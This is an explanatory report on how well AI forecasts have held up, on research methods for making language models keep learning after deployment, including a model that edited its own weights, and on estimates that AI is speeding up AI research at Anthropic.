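Company leaders tended to be too optimistic. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had graded five prominent predictions and found that only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were Hinton's forecast about radiologists and three claims about 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce.

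Todd judges the company leaders more kindly, estimating that what they said would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months. The two assessments are compatible, because the ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a failure, just like one that is wrong by decades. The ledger also selects the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Some newer predictions are even bolder. In November 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive in 2027.

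Some forecasts underestimated AI companies' revenue. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, put the largest company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

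Most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by 2026. This is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because economies rarely change much in a year or two. The forecasters underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

### Whether any group was more accurate

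In the Persuasion Tournament, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results, but this may reflect optimism about technology more than knowledge of AI. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all scored questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

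Both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that continued the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but by spring 2026 they expected slightly faster progress. The superforecasters thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by 2028, while the experts said 2030.

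AI systems can now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the forecaster Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had probably matched superforecasters on its test by July 2026, so Cowen was right by that measure.

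Forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions does not show whose long-run views to trust. In the Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Among AI Digest's volunteers, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

One reason is that people can agree about test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, whose median estimate for the arrival of AGI was about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it will take several decades. Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing all human work, so he and Lifland could both correctly predict the same score and still disagree by decades about when AI will be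 able to do every job.

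## Attempts to make large language models keep learning, 2024 to 2026

Lifland and Erdil could agree about benchmarks because a benchmark measures what a model can do when it is tested. Whether the model later gets better at a job depends on how it keeps what it learns. Developers tried three approaches to this between 2024 and 2026. They left the weights fixed and gave the model more to read, updated the weights often in small steps, or redesigned the network so that parts of it change during use.

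### Long inputs, notes and skill files

The simplest approach is to put everything the model needs into its input. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 2 million tokens (pieces of text), which the news site Transformer compares to 25 novels. But a transformer model stores keys and values for every token it has read. O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, point out that this store can grow to take up more memory than the model's weights. When the input is full, the model usually summarizes the conversation and continues from the summary, which loses detail.

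Notes save space because an agent can look up only the ones it needs. A skill file is a more organized note, with instructions for one type of task and sometimes programs to run. In the version Anthropic introduced in October 2025, the model first sees only a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when a task requires them. If an agent finds a mistake in the instructions for preparing invoices, it can correct the file for every agent that uses it later.

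An experiment with AI research agents gives some evidence that notes help. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) had 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra look for a better design for a small language model. Every agent could read the team's shared results and kept its own history and notes. A design's score was its average improvement over the starting design on three measures, scaled to be comparable. The team's best design scored 1.04. When the researchers erased the private histories between turns but left the shared results, the best design scored 0.56.

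This is close to the test of continual learning proposed earlier, which compares an agent that keeps what it learns with a copy reset every morning. However, each version was run only once, so some of the difference may be due to luck.

### Small updates to the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a trained network as it is and adds a small set of new weights. For a table of weights *W*, LoRA trains two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*, and the network then uses

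*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Removing *BA* restores the original model exactly. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but couldn't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

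A model can still forget while using the added weights. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and measured how far its score fell on a test of general knowledge. The score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by only 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. In this last method, the model has a large table of memory slots, and training changes only the slots that the new fact activates much more than other text does.

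O'Neill and Partridge doubt that this would be enough for a general model. Networks generalize by using the same features for many subjects, so there may be few slots that matter to one subject alone. They give the example of a network in which one part learns to send signal X for danger and another learns to respond to X. If an update makes the first part send Y instead, the second stops responding. A model that handles only insurance claims has fewer such connections to break, so they conclude that continual learning gets harder as a model covers more subjects. Their company, Baseten, is building infrastructure for running many specialized models, so it would benefit if they were right.

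O'Neill and Partridge consider continual learning essentially solved for narrow tasks such as summarizing documents, because a company can collect thousands of examples and retrain the model when the documents change. An employee's work is harder because nobody can list all the tasks in advance, and an employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it from then on.

According to 张's Chinese account, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said in September 2026 that a model begins to forget general abilities after hundreds of small updates for a single company or task. He was speaking in a discussion that Patel hosted with him, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Beren Millidge of Zyphra. The forgetting happens both with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on supplied answers, and with on-policy distillation, in which a second model corrects the first model's own answers. Reinforcement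 learning does less damage but also adds little new knowledge.

Millidge added that a model trained indefinitely from the same starting point eventually stops improving, so developers go back and train a new one. He had measured a similar decline in small models when he co-wrote the study in which language models got steadily worse at learning Vietnamese. O'Neill's "hundreds" is a rough figure from practice and probably varies with the size of the updates.

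### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

O'Neill's explanation was that reinforcement learning changes the weights very little. But *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the size of the weight changes did not reliably predict forgetting. How far training had changed the model's answers on the new task was a much better predictor.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a larger robot-control model on picking up a can. Some versions learned from supplied answers and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for success. The researchers then tested them on unrelated abilities. Among versions that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept far more of their old abilities.

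To measure the change in a model's answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ *p*₀(*y*) ln(*p*₀(*y*) / *p*(*y*))

Here *p*₀(*y*) and *p*(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after the new training. In one of their experiments, a small network had to label a picture of an even digit with any even digit, and a picture of an odd digit with any odd digit. The following invented figures for a picture of a 4 illustrate the difference.

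| Answer | Before | After reinforcement learning | After training on the label "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 66% | 1% |
| 8 | 30% | 33% | 98% |
| An odd digit | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.14 | 2.33 |

Both retrained networks are right 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples answers the network already gives and makes the correct ones more likely, so 4 remains twice as likely as 8. Supervised training moves the network towards whatever label someone chose, even if another correct answer was closer to its old behaviour.

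The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would change the small network's answers least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Developers could therefore reduce forgetting by choosing training answers close to what the model would have written.

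Reinforcement learning is not much help when the model has to learn something new, because it can only reward answers that the model tries. A model that has never seen this week's price list is unlikely to guess the prices, and learning a job involves many facts like these. This weakness may matter less to Cursor, whose frequent updates use reinforcement learning, because a coding model can look up such facts in the code.

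### Titans, Nested Learning and HOPE

Google researchers took a different approach in Titans, a design they published in December 2024. A small memory network runs beside a larger frozen one and changes its own weights as it reads. It changes most when the text is surprising, meaning that its prediction was far off. In simplified form, the rule is

*S*(new) = *η* *S*(old) − *ε* *g*
*M*(new) = (1 − *α*) *M*(old) + *S*(new)

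where *M* is a weight in the memory network, *g* is the slope of its error, *ε* is the step size and *S* is a running record of surprise. The numbers *η* and *α* set how long surprise lasts and how fast old memories fade.

The one-weight network from the start of this report had a weight of 1 and a slope of −16. With *ε* = 0.05, *η* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.1, *S* becomes 0.8 and the weight becomes 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. If the next item is no surprise, the slope is 0 but *S* is still 0.4, so the weight moves again, to 1.93. The lingering surprise helps the memory network record what comes just after an unexpected event. O'Neill and Partridge liked this feature but suspected that Titans partly reinvented older recurrent networks such as the LSTM.

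In November 2025 a Google team led by Ali Behrouz published Nested Learning, which has different parts of a model update at different speeds. In a standard transformer, attention adapts to every new word, while the other layers never change after release. Nested Learning adds blocks that update at intermediate rates, for example every 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens. The fast blocks pick up new material while the slow ones protect older knowledge.

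Behrouz's team built a model called HOPE to test this. It had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights and beat standard transformers of similar size on several benchmarks. The roboticist Chris Paxton told the publication Transformer that it still seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks", since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an estimated trillion weights. O'Neill and Partridge objected that people have to choose how many speeds to use and what those speeds are, with little to guide them.

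Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the idea was not new and Google was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". People still had to prepare the training data. It is also hard to tell which part of a network made a mistake when several parts learn at once. He thought a model that learned like a person would have to collect its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories. Google's tests of HOPE did not measure whether it could acquire new skills in real settings.

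HOPE could also still forget, because with the update rates in the example, all three blocks change together at the 1,000th token, leaving older knowledge unprotected. A follow-up paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), added periods without new input. During these periods, the model activates unused weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned, before the faster block changes again.

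The method was tested on translation into English from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages missing from the model's original training. Models that learned the languages one after the other using only in-context learning lost most of their gains. HOPE with three rounds of this transfer did almost as well learning them in sequence as it did learning each one separately. This is good evidence that the method reduces forgetting over a very short series of tasks, though people still chose the languages and supplied the material. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which announced the method in October 2026, still described deployed language models as "largely static".

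### A model that edited its own weights

In November 2026, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, to improve itself without any training. A blog post that month had described a leading model repairing a much smaller one, but here the model edited itself.

Each session began with a report of the model's results on practice mathematics problems. The model could run Python code up to 200 times to read and change its weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times, either to examine its internal activity or to answer problems with and without its latest edit. The software blocked gradient descent and other training methods, so the model had to choose every change by reasoning from its measurements.

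In one session, 80.5% of the model's answers had run out of space, but 96% of the finished ones were right. The model first edited a late layer, and its tests showed that this made things worse. It then compared its activity at layer 8 during 20 answers that finished and 20 that did not. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, *u*, which it scaled to length 1. It weakened the layer's output in that direction by 5%:

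*W*(new) = *W* − 0.05 *uu*ᵀ*W*

If the layer's output were (3, 4) and *u* were (1, 0), the edit would change the output to (2.85, 4). Accuracy on 490 problems the model had never seen rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra safeguard, a check on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit its edit. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy on the 490 problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. With eight answers to each problem, gains of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

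The best edit added 0.5 to a setting that controls how quickly each linear-attention layer's memory of earlier text fades. Afterwards, fewer answers hit the length limit. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached that limit. Much of the gain therefore probably came from the model finishing answers it could already work out, rather than from learning any mathematics.

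In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by replacing eight rows of one table in layer 30 with strong random noise. The copy could not solve any problems. They told the undamaged model only that some of the copy's values were corrupt. After several failed attempts, it found a weight 1,397 times as large as the typical weight in the same table. In the other tables it checked, no weight was more than 163 times the typical one. It limited the extreme values in the table with the largest weight and in 19 others.

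| Version | Accuracy on 200 new problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0% |
| Copy after the full repair | 33.0% |
| Copy with only the layer-30 table repaired | 55.0% |

The model had identified the right table, but its unnecessary changes to the others lowered the score by 22 points. The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on text. Across six image benchmarks, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the original model's score. However, the damage was unusually easy to spot because it consisted of extreme values. The experiment needed them because noise less than a third as strong had hardly affected the model.

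Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-weight model could rarely write working code and made no edits. The 4-billion and 9-billion models tried adding random noise to their weights. The 4-billion model eventually withdrew its edits, but the 9-billion model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That is plausible, but each smaller model completed only one session on each task.

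The eight sessions also do not amount to continual learning. Each started from the original weights, so the model never built on an earlier edit, and the order of the successes was partly luck. Every session depended on practice problems with known answers, which many jobs lack.

### Practice material and self-set goals

Models can already write useful practice material for themselves. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model rewrites new information before training on it, for example by turning a passage into a list of its implications. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for rewrites that improve its later answers. MIT News quotes Zweiger comparing the rewritten material to a study sheet, and reports that the model can also choose how fast to learn and how many times to go through the material.

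Behrouz and colleagues added a similar stage, called dreaming, to their sleep method. They tested the methods on questions about passages the model had studied but could no longer see.

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
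| Sleep with dreaming | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the material the models wrote. Training on the passages alone had little effect, perhaps because a model that has seen a fact stated one way may not recognize it in a question. Even with the best method, the models failed to answer more than half the questions correctly, a poor result for an assistant that has to remember an instruction it hears once.

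In these experiments people still chose the passages. Andrew Zhao and colleagues went further in May 2025 with Absolute Zero, in which a model invents programming problems and then tries to solve them. The model's reward for inventing a problem is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of its attempts that succeed, or zero if none do. A problem solved one time in four earns 0.75, and one that is always solved earns nothing. Like Schmidhuber's curiosity reward, this steers the system away from what it has mastered and from what it cannot learn. But people wrote the reward and chose programming as the subject, so this is at most a weak form of intrinsic drive.

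The agents in Liu and colleagues' experiment had more freedom. Each decided which weakness in the design to investigate, proposed an explanation, and stated what result would count against it. They still worked on an assigned problem and received a score for each design. According to 张, Millidge said that a system driving its own progress would have to propose a goal, pursue it, judge the result and propose another, and stay on course for a long time. He suspected that this independence might be among the hardest things for AI to copy because it comes so naturally to people. None of these experiments tested a model over a long period without an assigned problem.

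### Added layers and AI-designed networks

Developers have enlarged language models after training, much as Net2Net did with image classifiers. In January 2024 Chengyue Wu and colleagues added eight layers to the 32 in Meta's Llama 2 7B. At first, the new layers passed their input on unchanged. The researchers then trained only the new layers on programming and mathematics. Freezing the old ones preserved most of the model's general abilities. The researchers decided when and where to add the layers.

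The sleep method comes closer to architectural growth because it repeatedly activates new weights as the model learns, although the model does not decide for itself that it needs more capacity. Behrouz and colleagues tested the method with and without the extra weights on three sets of competition mathematics problems, using a model with 8 billion weights. The extra weights raised the scores by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points. One of the sets, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, and the model tried each 16 times, so a gain of one point is about five more right answers out of 480.

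AI systems have had more success at designing networks for others to train. The agents in Liu and colleagues' experiment worked on linear attention, which replaces a transformer's growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size. They started from a recent human design, Gated DeltaNet-2, and trained 63 candidates with about 150 million weights each. Their best, Context-First DeltaNet, added a second, simpler memory for information that is useful regardless of the query. The simple memory learns first, and the main one then learns to correct the remaining errors.

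Liu and colleagues trained both designs again with about 1.3 billion weights and the same amount of computation.

| Test | Human design | AI design |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Finding planted facts in a text | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Finding information in real documents | 32.52% | 33.41% |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. The gains are modest, but the AI design also beat two other human designs on every one of these tests. The winning design built on a failed attempt. One agent's change had improved text prediction but made retrieval worse, so another agent reversed the order in which the two memories learned.

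Other groups are measuring the same ability more broadly. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) tests AI agents on nine ways of making language models more efficient without lowering their quality. Work like this could speed up the search for a network that grows. But Context-First DeltaNet has a fixed structure, so it is an example of AI doing architecture research, not of architectural growth.

### Sutton and Javed's case for different methods

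Rich Sutton thinks most of this work starts from the wrong kind of system. In October 2026 he and Khurram Javed, his former student and the co-founder of Oak Lab, explained their position in an interview with Sequoia Capital. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so anything an agent knows is an approximation it has to keep correcting. On this view, a frozen model will always meet situations its training did not cover, however much text its developers collected. Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

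Sutton's belief that forgetting is curable rests on the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which replaces little-used units during training. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton and Dohare argue that standard deep learning loses plasticity because researchers specialized it for learning once. They think storing and replaying old examples amounts to admitting that the standard methods do not work. They write that better algorithms "are not hard to find", but that researchers have to start looking for them. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* summarizes his expectation that an agent that learns on the job would need no separate training phase, and that today's language models would become obsolete.

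The case is stronger on loss of plasticity than on forgetting, which the continual backpropagation experiments hardly tested. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", yet practice material that models wrote for themselves produced most of the gain in Behrouz and colleagues' test. The claim and the result don't quite conflict, because a model can use its own practice material to absorb a passage it has been given, but not to discover facts about the world that the passage leaves out. To discover those, it would need the direct experience that Sutton and Javed want their agents to learn from.

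Their approach would matter most for robots, which meet a far wider range of situations than text-only systems do. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had left John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. By October, Oak Lab's stated target was a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and stays coherent on the same 20 watts.

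## Dated predictions for continual learning made in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. The test in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) was whether an AI video editor, six months after he hired it, would understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would.

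Two months earlier, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company updates its leading model's weights every day from January 2027. The table lists these forecasts and others from the following months.

| Forecaster | Made in | Claim | Date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | A leading model never stops training | January 2027 | Its weights change daily |
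| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | Even chance that AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | 2032 | The video editor |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Even chance of the same ability | End of 2028 | The video editor |
| Dario Amodei | July 2025 | Continual learning may be easier than it seems | None | None |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Fixing agents' faults, including this one, takes about a decade | About 2035 | An agent worth hiring as an employee or intern |
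| Sholto Douglas | December 2025 | Probably solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 | None |
| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | An early version, then human level 5 to 10 years later | 2026, then about 2031 to 2036 | Learning at human level |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skill files and context will solve it | Within the year | "Plenty good enough" |

These dates are not directly comparable. The *AI 2027* team later explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later, which is normal when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Karpathy's estimate of a decade covers a list of faults, so he may expect continual learning before 2035. Poor computer use, another fault on his list, was already shrinking, since the best score on the OSWorld test roughly tripled during 2025.

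The daily updates in *AI 2027* are also much easier to achieve than the video editor. Cursor already releases new versions of its coding model as often as every five hours, though that model does only one kind of work. In the scenario, AI is not rapidly closing the gap with people in learning efficiency until September 2027.

### Arguments for late and early dates

Patel based his first forecast on more than a hundred hours spent building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten. A human editor who started at that level would improve by noticing what worked, but with a model he could only rewrite the instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one a longer set of written instructions. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to existing models,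 but seven years seemed long enough to find one because the first GPT had come out only seven years before.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also argued that the practice environments AI companies were paying for, which taught models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job. He described a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this would be easy to train for. Patel's objection was that laboratories prepare slides differently and tasks change from day to day, so somebody would have to keep building new training programs.

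The companies' spending is weaker evidence about when continual learning will arrive. Patel acknowledged that it makes sense to teach a model browser use once, for all its copies, even if each copy could learn it separately. A company could therefore buy this training and still expect continual learning soon.

Karpathy based his estimate on about 15 years of seeing how forecasts turned out. In remarks reposted in *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he says the remaining problems are solvable but difficult, and that on average "it just feels like a decade". Willison (2025) quotes his standard for an agent, which is something you would hire "almost like an employee or an intern". An estimate based on experience allows for delays that a list of technical steps leaves out. But it depends on which forecasts the person remembers, and experts' dates for Go and Atari were too late.

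The case for an early date also rests on precedent. Amodei called continual learning "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compared it to reasoning, which looked like a basic limit of language models until developers trained them on long chains of reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, estimates that OpenAI needed only about four months to build o1 once it knew the idea worked. An assessment from October 2025 scored both GPT-4 and GPT-5 at zero for long-term memory, but suggested that one advance on the scale of o1 might be enough to solve the problem.

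Patel drew the opposite lesson from o1. By his count, developers took two years after GPT-4 to carry out the simple-sounding idea of training a model on problems with checkable answers. Each view is right about a different stage. Building a solution may take months once someone has the idea, but nobody can say when someone will find it, and researchers have been proposing remedies for forgetting since 1990.

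Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the *AI 2027* team, agreed with most of Patel's June essay. In a comment on it, he said he expected AI to write code better than any human engineer by early 2028. He expected research to then speed up so much that an invention otherwise due in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. Fitting five years of work into one would require research to go five times as fast on average. His forecast therefore depends much more on that acceleration than on any particular method of continual learning.

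Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that models and people differed only in degree. People at work notice whether something went well and adjust, and he argued that reinforcement learning could work the same way. He said models judged their own work less reliably than people and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both.

Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it learned as efficiently as the best human learners. He estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations of computation, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as much as a person from the same amount of computation would end up far beyond human ability after one such run. He reasoned that models would either reach that efficiency late or need much more computation than a person to learn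 the same thing.

### A survey with nine published replies

A small survey of AI safety researchers in 2026 found little agreement. Nine people allowed the organizers to publish their answers, and seven of them estimated the chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, and three of those put it below 30%. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

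Seven answers are weak evidence of what the field thinks. Even if exactly half of all safety researchers thought the chance was below 50%, a random sample of seven would include five or more of them 23% of the time. This sample was not random, and the organizers described the survey as fairly low-effort.

The comments explain some of the spread. One person gave 40% for widespread use but would have given about 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another expected a wait of 10 to 15 years, and a third thought the definition too loose to forecast. Two thought continual learning required changes to the weights, while another suggested that agents inside AI companies, which share code and skill files, might already be close.

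Four of six thought that the first AI able to do most of the world's paid work would probably learn continually. The other two were not convinced, although Patel had called the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. The UK's AI Security Institute takes a position closer to Patel's, listing continual learning after deployment as one of eight indicators of progress on weaknesses that developers may have to fix before reaching AGI.

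### Whether context and notes are enough

Mowshowitz assumed in his forecast for 2026 that models would not need to change their weights. In February 2026 Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, explained why he held a similar view. When he gave Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked through his earlier work and found relevant problems. For instance, it might find that a dataset had needed an extra preparation step two months before, and plan for that step this time. Ball thought an engineer would learn the same thing over weeks on the job, and he saw no need for a breakthrough.

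That month the economist Samuel Hammond gave a technical reason to expect this. A transformer stores keys and values for everything in its input, and he argued that this store can make the model behave as if its weights had changed. The one-weight network used earlier to explain gradient descent shows how. Its weight is 1, so it outputs 2 for the input 2. The correct output is 6, so the error is 4. One step of gradient descent raises the weight to 1.8, and the network then outputs 5.4 for the input 3.

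A simple attention operation without softmax can give the same answer while the weight stays at 1. It stores 2, the example's input, as a key and 0.4, a tenth of the error, as a value. For an input of 3, the operation multiplies the input by the key and the value, giving 3 × 2 × 0.4 = 2.4. Adding the frozen network's output of 3 again gives 5.4. When the example leaves the input, the answer goes back to 3.

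Hammond expected developers to turn this temporary state into small weight changes between sessions, after checking that the updated model still behaved properly. But he doubted this would help much while companies kept releasing better models every few months. Mowshowitz pointed out that a successor would have to relearn anything a model had learned in its weights, but could read the old model's notes. Nathan Lambert had likewise argued in August 2025 that more context and computing power would be enough.

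Patel objects that much of what people learn at work is lost when they write it down. After he rewrote a few paragraphs of a draft himself, the model began making good suggestions for the next one, but it lost this sense of his style when the session ended. Even in programming, Claude Code would undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work because the summary of the session left out the reason for the improvement.

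Some loss is hard to avoid because text carries little information. *AI 2027* calculates that a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). The lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers have thousands of entries and could carry over 1,000 times as much. In the scenario, AI systems get a long-term memory made of such lists by the spring of 2027. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that in-context learning is also limited because it probably recombines ideas the model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones.

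Mowshowitz thought better notes would fix the problems in many of Patel's examples. A comment in the code can explain why an improvement should stay, and a file of edited paragraphs can teach a style. He also thought people were comparing a few hours of setting up a model with years of training an employee. An estimate he got from Claude, that people spend one hour learning for every two they work, seemed reasonable to him.

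Ball and Patel may both be right about their own work. Software projects leave a detailed written record, and Patel expected summaries to work better there than elsewhere. A video editor has to learn things that the person giving feedback may be unable to put into words. Tests of note-taking agents give both views some support. Notes clearly help, but even the best agent in *Continual Learning Exam* left most of its tasks unfinished. Nobody has yet published a six-month comparison between an agent that keeps its notes and a human hire.

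### Douglas's forecast at the end of 2026

Whether Douglas was right depends on the definition of continual learning. Under the weak definition, which saved notes can satisfy, it exists and is widely used. But he would then have been predicting something that had already happened, because he spoke in December 2025, two months after Anthropic introduced its skill files.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Patel's forecast has almost certainly failed under the strong definition. On 24 November, replying to critics of another essay, he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". This is one employer's opinion of one job, but video editing is the job he had named as the test. In October, Google researchers also still described deployed models as largely static.

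If Douglas's "probably" meant 70%, his Brier score is 0.09 under the weak definition and 0.49 under the strong one. His prediction clearly failed under the strong definition, though a forecaster who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten. Mowshowitz's forecast is also hard to score, because "plenty good enough" may be true for a programmer but not for Patel.

### METR's estimate of faster research

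In November 2026, discussion shifted from methods of continual learning to the overall speed of AI research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The team examined internal test results, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

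The figure of two is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where a model has less need to learn an employer's unwritten rules.

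Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each normally adds one unit a year, the total is two. To double that to four while compute still adds one, better methods have to add three, which is three times their usual contribution.

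Finding better methods takes both researchers' work, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

If *C* stays the same, tripling the rate requires nine times as much work. Cotra's full range is four to nine times, and she raises it to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two estimates are encouragingly close, but hers depends on the assumed formula, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

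The estimate surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz was less surprised, because Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. He also notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. That argument is much harder to make when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

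### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (A doubling that is 80% due to AI gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) This estimate put events five months ahead of their scenario.

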